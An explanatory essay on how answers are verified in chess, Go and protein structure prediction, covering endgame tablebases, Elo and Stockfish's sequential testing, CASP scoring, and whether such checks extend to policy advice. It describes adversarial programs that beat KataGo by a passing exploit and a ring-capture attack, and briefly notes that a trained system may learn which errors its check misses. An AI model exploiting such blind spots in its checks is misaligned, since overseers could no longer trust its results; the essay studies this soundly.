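# Cheap ground truth in chess, Go and protein folding, and whether its lessons carry over to open-ended tasks

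## What does it mean to check an answer you could not have found yourself?

Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, settled by rules, measurement or events rather than opinion. In chess and Go, the rules settle who has won. In protein structure prediction, which works out the three-dimensional shape a chain of amino acids folds into, a laboratory measurement settles how close a prediction came. AI systems in these three fields produce answers that human experts could not have found and often cannot explain. People use the answers anyway because they can check them without understanding them. People now also ask AI systems for forecasts, research findings, business strategy and policy advice, where such checks are slower, rarer or missing. How far people should extend their trust in chess engines to these answers depends on what a check consists of and how it can fail.

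### A king move and a fuel subsidy

Programmers have solved all chess endgames with up to seven pieces on the board. Their databases, called endgame tablebases, list the result of every such position with best play on both sides, and the moves that lead to it. *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions*, an article from the chess publisher ChessBase, shows one of these wins. White moves only the king for the first eight moves, from e6 down to e2 and back up to c4, while the black knights move around it. On the next move, only one choice keeps the win, and every other choice lets Black draw. The writer invites readers to note down five candidates and then see whether the right one is among them. The article also describes a test in which someone showed five top players two positions from a database win, one of them twelve such forced choices after the other, and asked which came first. Garry Kasparov,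 the former world champion, burst out laughing because both looked equally obscure.

A chess engine that consults the database plays these moves immediately. Anyone who doubts them can play Black against it, try as many defences as they like, and lose every time. These losses show that moving the king to c4 wins, but they don't explain why.

Suppose an AI system advises a finance ministry to phase out a fuel subsidy over three years rather than one. The officials find the reasoning persuasive and follow it. Three years later, prices are stable and there have been no riots. A supporter credits the schedule and a sceptic credits low oil prices, but neither can rerun those years with a one-year phase-out to find out who is right. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe the same difficulty on a larger scale in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They argue that the twentieth century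 would surely have been very different if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can know how.

The king move and the subsidy schedule might both be superhuman outputs, meaning answers better than the best people could produce. We can establish this only for the king move, because it has an outcome signal, an observable result that indicates whether an output succeeded, such as a won game or a forecast that came true. An outcome signal is evidence about the ground truth and can mislead, as when a player wins by luck.

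A system can outperform human experts and still be wrong. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians with statistical formulas and other mechanical procedures. The procedures did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. The procedures' forecasts were still often wrong, though less often than the clinicians'.

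Finding an answer is generation, and checking a proposed answer is verification. A sudoku takes much longer to fill in than to check, though researchers dispute how far that pattern extends. People can sometimes verify an answer they could not have generated. Few can quickly name the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but almost everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. Kahneman and Klein make much the same point about Kasparov and Bobby Fischer, who saw patterns that other grandmasters could not, though weaker players recognised the idea once someone led them through it. The database endgame is a harder case because being led through it does not help, so the result is the only evidence that the moves are right.

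### A system's record and one particular answer

A system's record over many cases doesn't test the answer in front of you, though people often talk as if it did. With the endgame move, they can test the answer itself. The same is true of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons, a problem that the AI researcher Jason Wei discusses in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He takes it from the work of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions and keeps the best. Anyone can measure a proposed packing, so it makes no difference whether its author is usually right. Wei notes that generalising to other problems, the usual test in machine learning, hardly matters when the one solution is what people want.

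When nobody can check a particular answer, we have to rely on the system's track record. If a system has passed *n* checks without a failure, and the checks were a random sample of the cases that matter, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Three hundred checks without a failure put the rate below about 1%. But a system that is right 95% of the time will still give about fifty wrong answers in a thousand, and its track record doesn't show which ones they are.

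The condition that the sample be random often fails. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are good at some of their tasks and poor at others that look similar. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced. A good record on the first task is poor evidence about the second, and both the professional and onlookers have trouble telling where the skill ends.

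Inferring general quality from one result is no safer. In Kahneman and Klein's account, poker reliably rewards skill over time but doesn't guarantee that any given bet succeeds. An even-money bet that wins 55% of the time is a good bet, but it still loses 45% of the time. The chance of more wins than losses is only about 82% over a hundred tries, but it passes 99.9% over a thousand. One big gamble that succeeds is therefore about as little evidence of a bold executive's skill as one winning hand is of a poker player's.

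The ministry cannot test its schedule against the alternative, and the adviser's record does not help because the earlier recommendations are just as untested.

### Five properties of an outcome signal

Outcome signals differ in how many resources they require, how soon they arrive, how much they depend on chance, which cases they cover and whether the system being tested can influence them. Differences in resources and delay are the easiest to see. A program can play another game of chess using few resources and have the result soon after. By contrast, Wei gives the example of a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population.

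Noise is the share of a result that is due to chance. Repeating a trial many times averages it out, as a poker player can do by playing more hands, but this is practical only when each trial is cheap and quick. With one trial every few years, the noise remains.

Another problem is that feedback may cover only some cases. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes a personnel manager who hires only applicants who score above a cut-off on a test. The manager sees how the hired people perform but never how the rejected ones would have done. The test may have rejected excellent candidates for years without the manager finding out. Hiring more people by the same rule adds data only about applicants who passed.

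A check is not independent when the system being checked, or the people acting on its advice, help produce the result. Hogarth and colleagues retell a story about an early twentieth-century New York hospital physician who was known for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He did it by feeling patients' tongues, and his forecasts always came true because his unwashed hands spread the infection between patients. Each new case gave him easy, almost noise-free feedback that seemed to confirm his skill. A milder form of the same mistake can happen in the endgame. If the engine took its move from the database, looking the move up in that database adds nothing, so somebody has to compute the database again from the rules or play the position out.

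| Property | What it measures | The king move | The subsidy schedule | Nearest item in Wei's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per check | Cost of one more result | Almost nothing | No second attempt at any price | Scalable to verify |
| Delay | Time until the result arrives | Moments | Years | Fast to verify |
| Noise | Share of chance in the result | None | Large: oil prices, harvests, elections | Low noise |
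| Coverage | Which cases yield a result | Every position with up to seven pieces | Only the schedule the ministry chose | None |
| Independence | Whether the system or its users can shape the result | High, if someone recomputes the database | Doubtful: officials who adopted the plan may also report on it | None |

Wei's own list has five items, and only three of them match. He wants a task to have an objective truth, and its solutions to be fast to verify (within seconds), scalable to verify (many at the same time), low in noise, and open to a continuous reward that ranks them from better to worse. The lists differ because Wei is asking what makes a signal good for training. He proposes a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A continuous reward helps training, but someone deciding whether to rely on a finished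 answer doesn't need one. Wei also points out that averaging many pass-or-fail results gives much the same effect as a continuous reward.

Objective truth, which Wei explains as everyone agreeing on what good solutions are, is more a feature of the task than of the signal. It differs slightly from ground truth. Bettors can disagree about a match until it ends, but the result still gives them a ground truth. A committee may agree unanimously about a question that has no ground truth.

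Wei's essay does mention coverage, though not in its list, when he remarks that a programming problem becomes quick to check once someone has written test cases "with ample coverage". The essay does not mention independence, which may be the most important of the five for trust, since a system trained against a signal has had every opportunity to learn which errors the signal misses. Low noise in Wei's sense, a tight correlation between verification and the quality of the solution, would rule out such gaps, but measuring that correlation takes a second, better check.

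The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a shorter list by Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher. For a system to practise a task, Karpathy writes, the environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable. The subsidy doesn't meet the first condition, because the ministry can't return to the year in which it made its decision.

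### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

These properties describe the signal, but AI safety researchers also commonly use a set of terms that describe the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, which it credits to the researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as drawing out the implications of a research paper, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Perhaps surprisingly, identifying objects in an image is also fuzzy, because nobody can write down exactly what counts as a bus.

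A fuzzy task can still be easy to check, just as people recognise buses very well without a definition. Bowkis and colleagues therefore single out a narrower group, hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They fear that AI safety work includes many of these tasks.

Adding judges improves an uncertain judgement but worsens a systematically wrong one. Suppose that eleven judges each get a question right 60% of the time and err independently. Their majority verdict is right about 75% of the time, and a larger panel would do better. If a shared misconception makes each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse. Repeating a systematically wrong judgement is closer to the typhoid physician's confirmations. The judges may be unable to tell the two cases apart, since a panel with a shared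 misconception may also agree strongly.

Crispness and a usable signal do not always occur together. "Will this treaty still be in force in 2100?" is a crisp question, but its outcome will come too late to help anyone deciding today. The bus example has no written criterion, but it can be checked reliably in under a second.

### Where expert judgement gets its reliability

When no outcome signal exists, the natural fallback is to ask an expert whether the machine's answer looks right. Kahneman and Klein wrote their paper to work out when such a judgement deserves trust, and they started from opposing positions. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without comparing options. Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of intuition, beginning with his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure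 he could predict their performance, even after statistics from the officer school showed that the forecasts were almost worthless.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* is a joint paper by two researchers who expected to disagree and mostly did not. It concludes that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, together with prolonged practice in which feedback is "both rapid and unequivocal". Chess masters have both. So do nurses in neonatal intensive care, some of whom could spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers later identified the cues by interviewing the nurses, and some were the reverse of the signs of infection in adults. An unexplained judgement can therefore be sound, for nurses as for chess engines, provided that results keep coming in to check it. The paper also cites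 an earlier review that lists stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among the professions where experience did not produce expertise. An expert's confidence is no guide to whether their intuition is reliable. The paper interprets other people's studies and reports no new experiment, but agreement between two researchers with such different starting points gives its conclusions some support.

Hogarth calls these two situations kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind one, feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes directly to the judgements that led to them. In a wicked one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth and colleagues count a test with random error as kind, even if its predictions are weaker than those available in some wicked environments, because what people learn from it is accurate, though limited. An environment is wicked when what people learned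 from differs systematically from what they must now judge, as with the personnel manager's missing candidates. Hogarth and colleagues warn that larger samples may not help in these cases.

For a task like the subsidy, this makes asking an expert much less reassuring. The minister's senior economist cannot observe the one-year version of events either, and has spent a career receiving feedback that was late, sparse and open to several readings. The economist may still know a great deal, including short-run effects that show up promptly in the data. But the lack of an outcome signal that prevents anyone from grading the machine has also made it harder for the economist to learn to judge such answers.

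Hogarth and colleagues suggest building kind environments on purpose as a partial remedy. In earlier experiments, two of them showed people simulated outcomes of chance processes one after another, and the participants then accurately answered probability problems that people usually get wrong. That worked because the experimenters knew the process and could program it correctly. A simulated economy on which ministers could practise subsidy reform would have to correctly model how prices and voters would respond to a three-year schedule, which is what the ministry wanted to know.

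## What does a game result prove about a chess or Go program?

Chess is much easier to simulate than an economy because its rules define the game completely. A short program can determine that a king is in check with no legal escape, which ends the game regardless of how anyone judges the earlier moves. Go takes more care because a game ends when both players stop playing, and someone then has to count the score.

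### Scoring a finished game of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. John Tromp's page *The game of Go* reduces the game to ten rules that a computer can apply. The game ends after two consecutive passes. Each player scores one point for each of her stones on the board and one for each empty point that reaches only her colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path of neighbouring empty points leads from it to a stone of that colour. A program can carry out this method, called area scoring, without judging who played well.

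People still have to choose the rules. White, who moves second, usually receives a fixed bonus called komi. The Computer Olympiad (2010), a tournament for game-playing programs, set it at 7.5 points. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set it at 6.5 in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* for their experiments on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. If Black finishes seven points ahead on the board, Black wins by half a point with a komi of 6.5 and loses by half a point with a komi of 7.5.

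Human players rarely play on until a computer could score the board. They usually stop once they agree which groups are dead, meaning the opponent could capture them if play continued, according to teaching notes from the University of Alberta. They remove those groups and count. If they can't agree, they play on or a referee decides. The Japanese method, territory scoring, relies more heavily on this agreement. It counts surrounded empty points plus captured stones, so a player who proves that a group is dead by capturing it may fill in her own territory and lose points. Under area scoring she loses nothing by doing this, because a stone counts as much as the empty point it covers. KataGo's published rules therefore end an area-scored game at once but add two clean-up phases under territory scoring. The two methods seldom produce different winners. The British Go Association's *American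 Go Association Rules* demonstrates that the two scores are always the same in normal play under the American rules.

Wang and colleagues found a case where the choice of rules did matter. They trained an "adversary" program to beat KataGo when KataGo chose its moves from its neural network alone, without looking ahead. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in an area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, then the adversary passed, which ended the game. Human players would normally have removed the stray stones as dead and given KataGo the win. Under Tromp's rules, the empty points around those stones reached both colours and counted for neither player, so the adversary won. It won 99.9% of its games this way.

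The suspicion that KataGo was following human custom seems wrong, because Wang and colleagues had switched off its human-style options and it had trained on a version of these rules more than on any other. The result correctly showed who won under the agreed rules, though many Go players would have had different rules in mind. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the outcome, the adversary that had been beating it lost all 1,000 test games.

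### From results to a measure of strength

One result shows who won one game. To compare players over many games, chess organisations use the Elo system, which predicts scores from the difference between two ratings. In the version that Glickman and Doan (2025) set out in *The US Chess Rating system*, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

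where a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 10/11, or about 91%. After a tournament, a player's rating generally rises if the total score exceeds the sum of the expected scores, and falls if it is lower. The calculation uses the scores and the opponents' ratings, and takes no account of the moves.

Suppose a new version of a program is 20 Elo points stronger than the old one. Its expected score is then 52.9%, which is 2.9 percentage points above even. If every game is decisive, each scores 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the average over *n* games has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The gap equals two standard errors when 2 × 0.5/√n = 0.0288, which gives about 1,200 games.

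Draws reduce the number of games needed, because a drawn game scores half a point, which is close to the average and so adds almost no variance. The programmer Ed Schröder posted results from 27,000 games between chess engines in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, and 62.1% were draws. At that rate the variance per game falls from about 0.25 to about 0.094, and about 450 games are enough.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Decisive games for a gap of two standard errors | Games needed if 62.1% are draws |
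|---|---|---|---|
| 44 points | 56.3% | about 250 | about 90 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | about 1,200 | about 450 |
| 5 points | 50.7% | about 19,000 | about 7,300 |
| 2 points | 50.3% | about 121,000 | about 46,000 |

A lead of two standard errors is modest evidence that the new version is stronger. If the two versions were equally strong, the new one would get a lead that large by luck in about one match in 44. A version that is 20 points stronger would fall short of that lead in about half of 1,200-game matches.

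Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing early and describe the modified version as about as strong as the original, which it beat in 456 of 1,000 games. The standard error over 1,000 decisive games is about 1.6 percentage points, so the modified version's score, 4.4 points below even, is nearly three standard errors short. The change probably lowered KataGo's rating by around 30 points, which is small next to its lead over human players but unlikely to be luck.

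Matches against people are much shorter. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, which let him place two stones before KataGo's first move. Some analysts had thought that a human might need six. Shin said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. He was right to be cautious, because a player who wins only one game in three has a 26% chance of winning at least two out of three.

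### Accepting a change without knowing why it works

Developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine, use match results to judge almost every change to the program. They submit each proposed change to Fishtest, a testing system in which volunteers' computers play the changed version against the current one. Most changes are worth a few rating points at best, so a match of fixed length would need tens of thousands of games every time. Stopping a match as soon as the new version is ahead would save games but accept many useless changes, because a version that is no stronger will still be ahead at some point in most long matches.

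The developers instead use a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks at the score. They choose two possible gains, such as 0 and 2 points. As results come in, the server divides the probability of those results if the true gain were the higher value by their probability if it were the lower one. If the developers tolerate a 5% risk of each kind of mistake, they accept the change when this ratio reaches 19 to 1 and reject it when the ratio falls to 1 to 19. Otherwise the games continue.

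Suppose the test compares a gain of 0 with a gain of 20 points and no games are drawn. Each win multiplies the ratio by 0.529/0.5, or about 1.06, and each loss multiplies it by 0.471/0.5, or about 0.94. If the true gain is 20 points, the test stops after about 1,600 games on average, while a fixed-length match with the same error rates would need about 3,300.

Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes refinements for testing with real games. Colour matters greatly in Schröder's results, where White won 8,535 games and Black only 1,692. Fishtest therefore treats games as pairs, in which each version plays both sides. A pair has five possible total scores, from two losses to two wins, and counting pairs takes far fewer games than counting single results. The server estimates unknown quantities, such as how often the pairs are even, from the results. It also looks for volunteers' machines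 whose results differ suspiciously from the rest.

Stockfish's developers measure gains in "normalised Elo", which adjusts for how much results vary, so that the expected length of a test doesn't depend on the share of draws. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives the bounds as 0 and 2 points in short games and 0.5 and 2.5 in longer ones. A change must normally pass the short test and then the long one. With a 5% error rate, a change that adds no strength would pass the first test at most one time in 20 and both at most one time in 400, so a few will get through over thousands of proposals. For removing code, the developers use bounds of −1.75 and 0.25, so a removal can pass without adding any strength.

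None of these steps requires anyone to know why a change helps. A developer may have a theory about pawn structure, but the change is judged by its results and can pass even if the theory is wrong. The accumulated gains are large. The Stockfish team reports that version 19 is up to 44 points stronger than version 18 and wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. Strictly, these results cover only games against version 18, with openings and time limits the testers chose.

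### Positions that ordinary games never reach

A test match between two strong programs samples the positions that arise when both try to play well. Wang and colleagues looked for other positions by training a new adversary against a version of KataGo that could no longer pass early. This adversary leads KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a setting stronger than any human player, though amateurs could beat the adversary. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, but *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that another adversary won 56% of games against a KataGo network from May 2024.

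Elo ratings cannot describe these results. A 97% score against KataGo would put the adversary about 600 points above KataGo and far above any professional, yet amateurs beat the adversary. Elo gives each player a single number, which works well only if players who beat strong opponents also beat weak ones.

Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. The 3/*n* rule for a clean record doesn't limit the failure rate against an opponent who searches for failures, because that opponent doesn't choose games at random. This gap matters little to an amateur who wants advice on a normal position, but a great deal to anyone using a system that others have reason to attack.

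### Checking a single move

A match record doesn't show whether a particular move was sound. One way to check is to let the same program search for longer. KataGo searches by building a tree of possible continuations, adding a position with each "visit", and uses its neural network to evaluate the positions at the ends of the branches. If the program switches to a different move after a longer search, there is good reason to doubt the original, since the extra visits may have found a strong reply. If it still chooses the original, the search has ruled out some replies, but the same network evaluated all the new positions and may be wrong about them in the same way.

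Wang and colleagues measured how much a longer search helps KataGo against the ring attack. Their adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures are rough because they come from only 50 games each. Even at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer, KataGo lost most of the games.

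Longer searches also change judgements in ordinary play. KataGo's opening books for the small 9 by 9 board store the results of very large searches. The 2026 release, *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update*, contained about 70% more data than before. Most lines previously rated as draws kept that rating, but some other evaluations changed sharply. Someone relying on one of those lines could not have known in advance that its evaluation would change.

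Another check is to compare the engine's evaluation with a second engine's. If one engine rates a position as won and the other as lost, at least one of them is wrong. A single engine must also be wrong somewhere if it gives incompatible evaluations of equivalent positions. Agreement between engines is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each engine misjudges one position in 100 and their errors are independent, both misjudge the same position about once in 10,000. If half of each engine's errors instead come from a shared cause, both are wrong about once in 200, fifty times as often.

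Engines can share errors because one has learned from the other. The Stockfish team trained the networks for version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a network from Leela, a rival chess engine. If Leela misevaluates a type of position, Stockfish may well have learned the same error. Because the two programs search in different ways, their agreement is still some evidence that an evaluation is correct, but weaker evidence than if they had been trained independently.

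Programs can also share errors without any copying. The website *Adversarial policies in Go*, which accompanies the Go experiments, lists five other strong programs that lose to ring attacks, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, each searching 100,000 visits per move. Someone who checked KataGo's evaluation of a ring against Leela Zero's could therefore have found that both programs wrongly rated it safe.

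Tseng and colleagues tested whether the engines' common network design caused the weakness. They built a Go program around a different kind of network, and it lost to the same attack. They suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains by playing against itself and so rarely meets an unfamiliar style. Their result makes it harder to choose a second engine, since a different design did not make the new program's errors independent. Experiments like this do not show how often chess engines share errors in ordinary positions.

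Endgame tablebases, the source of the winning king move, are exact, so a correct one never needs revising, unlike an opening book. To build one, a program lists every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces and marks as lost those in which the player to move is checkmated. It then works backwards, marking a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this step until it can mark nothing more, and the remaining positions are draws.

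The program that builds an endgame table could contain a bug, but a much simpler program can check the table if it records the number of moves to mate. Every position marked as a win in *n* moves must have a move to a position marked as lost in *n* − 1, and each of the other labels has a similar test. If every entry passes, the whole table is right, and no one has to trust the program that built it. The table is exact only for a given set of rules. In tournament play, either player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so a few positions that the table marks as wins are draws in practice.

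Tablebases can show whether an engine's move keeps a win, and they can expose errors that two engines share. But tablebases cover only positions with seven or fewer pieces, and a game starts with 32, so an engine's evaluation in the middle of a game remains an estimate.

### Whether the move was best, and why

A win proves even less about individual moves than about the program. The winner may have made several poor moves that the opponent failed to punish, or that were less serious than the opponent's own mistakes. Shin lost the first game of his match against KataGo after 245 moves, but he thought the program's second move might have been a mistake worth about one point, according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

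Even a very strong engine sometimes misses the best move. Stockfish normally concentrates on the line it prefers and examines other moves only far enough to dismiss them. *Useful data*, from the Stockfish project, compares this with a setting that makes the engine analyse its five best moves in full. At the same nominal depth, the fuller analysis made it about 64 points stronger, so some of the moves it normally dismissed must have been better than the ones it played. At the same time limit, the fuller analysis made Stockfish 15.1 about 235 points weaker, because it had less time to look ahead. Developers who want to win games therefore have good reason to avoid the fuller analysis, though a player studying a game afterwards may prefer it.

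The meaning of "best" is also unclear when the exact answer can't be computed. Shin said that the move made his month of preparation useless and that he never played the way he had wanted to. If he was right, the move may have been inferior against perfect play but excellent against him, which would suit a program that began the game 18 points behind. The result fits that explanation, but it would also fit if Shin's estimate was wrong and the move was good against anyone, or if the move made no difference and KataGo won because of later fighting.

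Someone could test these explanations by playing many games from that position, with and without the move, as Fishtest does with changes to Stockfish. Those games would show whether the move helps a program against other programs, but not whether it worked on Shin because it surprised him, since he can't meet it unprepared a second time. Players who want to know why a move worked have to rely on commentary, which can be convincing even when the move is bad, as experimenters have found by giving chess players advisers who lie.

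## How does an experiment check a predicted protein structure?

A protein's shape depends on physics, not on rules people wrote, so no short program can settle whether a predicted structure is right. Someone has to measure the real protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about twenty kinds, and biologists can read their order cheaply. Measuring how the chain folds takes far longer, so they use programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold to predict the shape from the order.

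### From a crystal or a frozen film to a structure

X-ray crystallography has produced most of the measured structures. Researchers make and purify the protein, then look for conditions in which its molecules will pack into a crystal. This can take many attempts and may never succeed. They fire X-rays at the crystal, and electrons in the protein scatter the rays. Because the crystal repeats the same molecule in a regular grid, the scattered waves reinforce each other in certain directions and leave a pattern of spots on a detector. A computer uses the spots to calculate a density map, which shows where the electrons are.

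The calculation needs both the strength of each wave and its phase, which is where the wave is in its cycle when it arrives, but the detector records only the strength. Researchers recover the phases with further experiments, or start from the phases that a similar structure would produce. In recent years that similar structure has often been an AlphaFold prediction.

Cryo-electron microscopy, or cryo-EM, images proteins without crystallizing them. Researchers freeze a thin film of solution containing many copies of the protein and image it with a beam of electrons. Each copy appears as a faint, noisy shadow seen from an unknown angle. Software works out the angles and combines the shadows, often hundreds of thousands of them, into a density map.

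With either method, researchers still have to fit a chain of atoms into the map, adjusting it until the model agrees with the data and with known chemistry, such as the usual lengths of bonds. A sharp map leaves little room for choice, but where part of the protein moves about, the map is blurred and people place the atoms partly by judgement or leave them out. To guard against forcing a fit, crystallographers set aside some of the spots, usually 5 to 10%, and check whether the finished model predicts them. The published structure is therefore a model that closely estimates the ground truth, which is the molecule's actual shape.

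Measuring a protein's structure by experiment is expensive, as Understanding AI notes in *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. The American team that helps run the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, assumes about $100,000 per structure when it estimates the cost of replacing the archive. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that determining a single structure takes months to years of work.

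### Predicting before the answer is public

A match with a published structure proves little, because the program may have learned from that structure. AlphaFold, for example, trained on the Protein Data Bank. To test programs fairly, researchers need proteins whose structures have been measured but not yet released, or are about to be measured. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has collected such proteins every two years since 1994.

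The organisers first ask laboratories for structures they expect to make public soon. From about May to July, the organisers post the amino acid sequences and research groups submit predicted structures. In the 2022 round, automatic servers had 72 hours to submit and other groups usually had three weeks (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2023, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*). As the measured coordinates arrive, the organisers compute how closely each prediction matches them. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the parts of the experiment they assess, then judge the results. The organisers publish the predictions along with the scores, so a group can't hide its failures.

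The timing makes the check unusually independent. Nobody can tune a program to an answer that is not yet public, and the laboratories that measure the proteins have no stake in which program wins. But there are few results to check against. According to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 round of CASP drew more than 128,000 submissions from 110 groups but had only 101 targets to compare them with. Of these, 48 came from X-ray crystallography and 49 from cryo-EM. At $100,000 each, the 101 measurements would cost about $10 million, but CASP gets them free because 56 research groups were making them for their own reasons. A chess developer can collect 101 game results on one computer in an afternoon.

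### Scoring a model with GDT_TS

CASP's best-known score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". It uses one atom from each amino acid, the alpha carbon, which lies in the backbone of the chain. A computer lays the predicted structure over the measured one and finds the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring alpha carbons are about 3.8 Å apart. The score is the average of the four percentages:

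GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

A chain of ten amino acids might have two models, A and B. In model A, the atoms lie 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 3 and 9 Å from their measured positions, so most of the chain is very accurate but one end points the wrong way. In model B, every atom is 3 Å from its measured position.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms within 1 Å | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
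| Atoms within 2 Å | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Atoms within 4 Å | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Atoms within 8 Å | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GDT_TS | 80 | 50 |
| Root mean square deviation | 3.1 Å | 3.0 Å |

The last row shows an older measure, the square root of the average squared distance. By this measure, the two models are about equal, because squaring lets the one stray atom in model A outweigh the nine good ones. If that atom were 20 Å out, model A's deviation would rise to about 6.5 Å, while its GDT_TS would stay at 80. The real GDT_TS calculation also searches for the best overlay separately at each distance, which this example ignores.

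According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, a random model scores 20 to 30 on this scale, a correctly folded one around 50, and one as accurate as an experiment around 90.

A high GDT_TS does not show that the whole predicted structure is accurate. The score ignores the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone and do much of the protein's chemistry. It can also cover only part of a protein, because assessors may score two sections of a chain separately, as "evaluation units", when each is accurate but the angle between them doesn't match the measured one. In 2022 they split a protein of 1,040 amino acids like this. The best scores for its two units were 88 and 90, although one section was visibly out of place when the whole prediction was laid over the whole measured structure. The organisers think the joint is probably flexible, so the predicted and measured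 angles could both be right, but they acknowledge that scores for separate units can mislead.

### What the blind tests have found

For most of CASP's history, programs did well only when they could copy from a related protein of known structure. In 2018, neural network methods produced the correct fold for a majority of targets. AlphaFold 2 appeared in 2020, and the assessors judged predictions competitive with experiment for about two thirds of single-protein targets. Two years later, the best models had alpha-carbon deviations below 3 Å for over 90% of targets and below 1 Å for 40%.

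By 2024, predictions of single protein chains had very little room left to improve. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the field predicted the correct fold for every evaluation unit, though irregular stretches of chain, shortened sequences and shape changes caused by neighbouring chains were still difficult. Scores had barely changed since 2022. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this to experimental error, because for most proteins the models already agree with the measurements about as closely as that error allows.

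The same round found much weaker results elsewhere:

- **Complexes.** Many proteins work only when joined to others. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging, particularly antibodies bound to the molecules they recognise, and finds that each group got only about a quarter of these right.
- **RNA.** For this chemical relative of DNA, neural networks did no better than older methods, and both did badly when no related structure was available. In one molecule, the closest model reproduced nearly all the standard pairings between the building blocks and none of the six unusual ones.
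- **Several shapes.** Many proteins switch between shapes as they work. Of ten targets with more than one distinct shape, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one of these included an accurate model of a shape that nobody had seen before.
- **Drug-like molecules.** AlphaFold 3, the newest version, placed small molecules in their binding sites with a median error just over 1 Å. Practitioners count anything within 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that a chemist choosing the next compound to make would accept more than about 1 Å, so about half the predictions would fail.

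The drug-like molecules also show that even a perfectly correct structure may not be enough, because chemists want to know how strongly a molecule binds as well as where. Predicted binding strengths had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the measured ones, so the methods put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions did not improve in a second attempt, when the organisers gave the groups the measured structures.

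CASP's organisers (2026) describe a "performance plateau" after the 2024 round. They designed the 2026 round around the failures, asking laboratories for antibody complexes, RNA, very large proteins and proteins with few known relatives. By early June, CASP had released 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets. Results were due just before a conference in Rome at the end of November.

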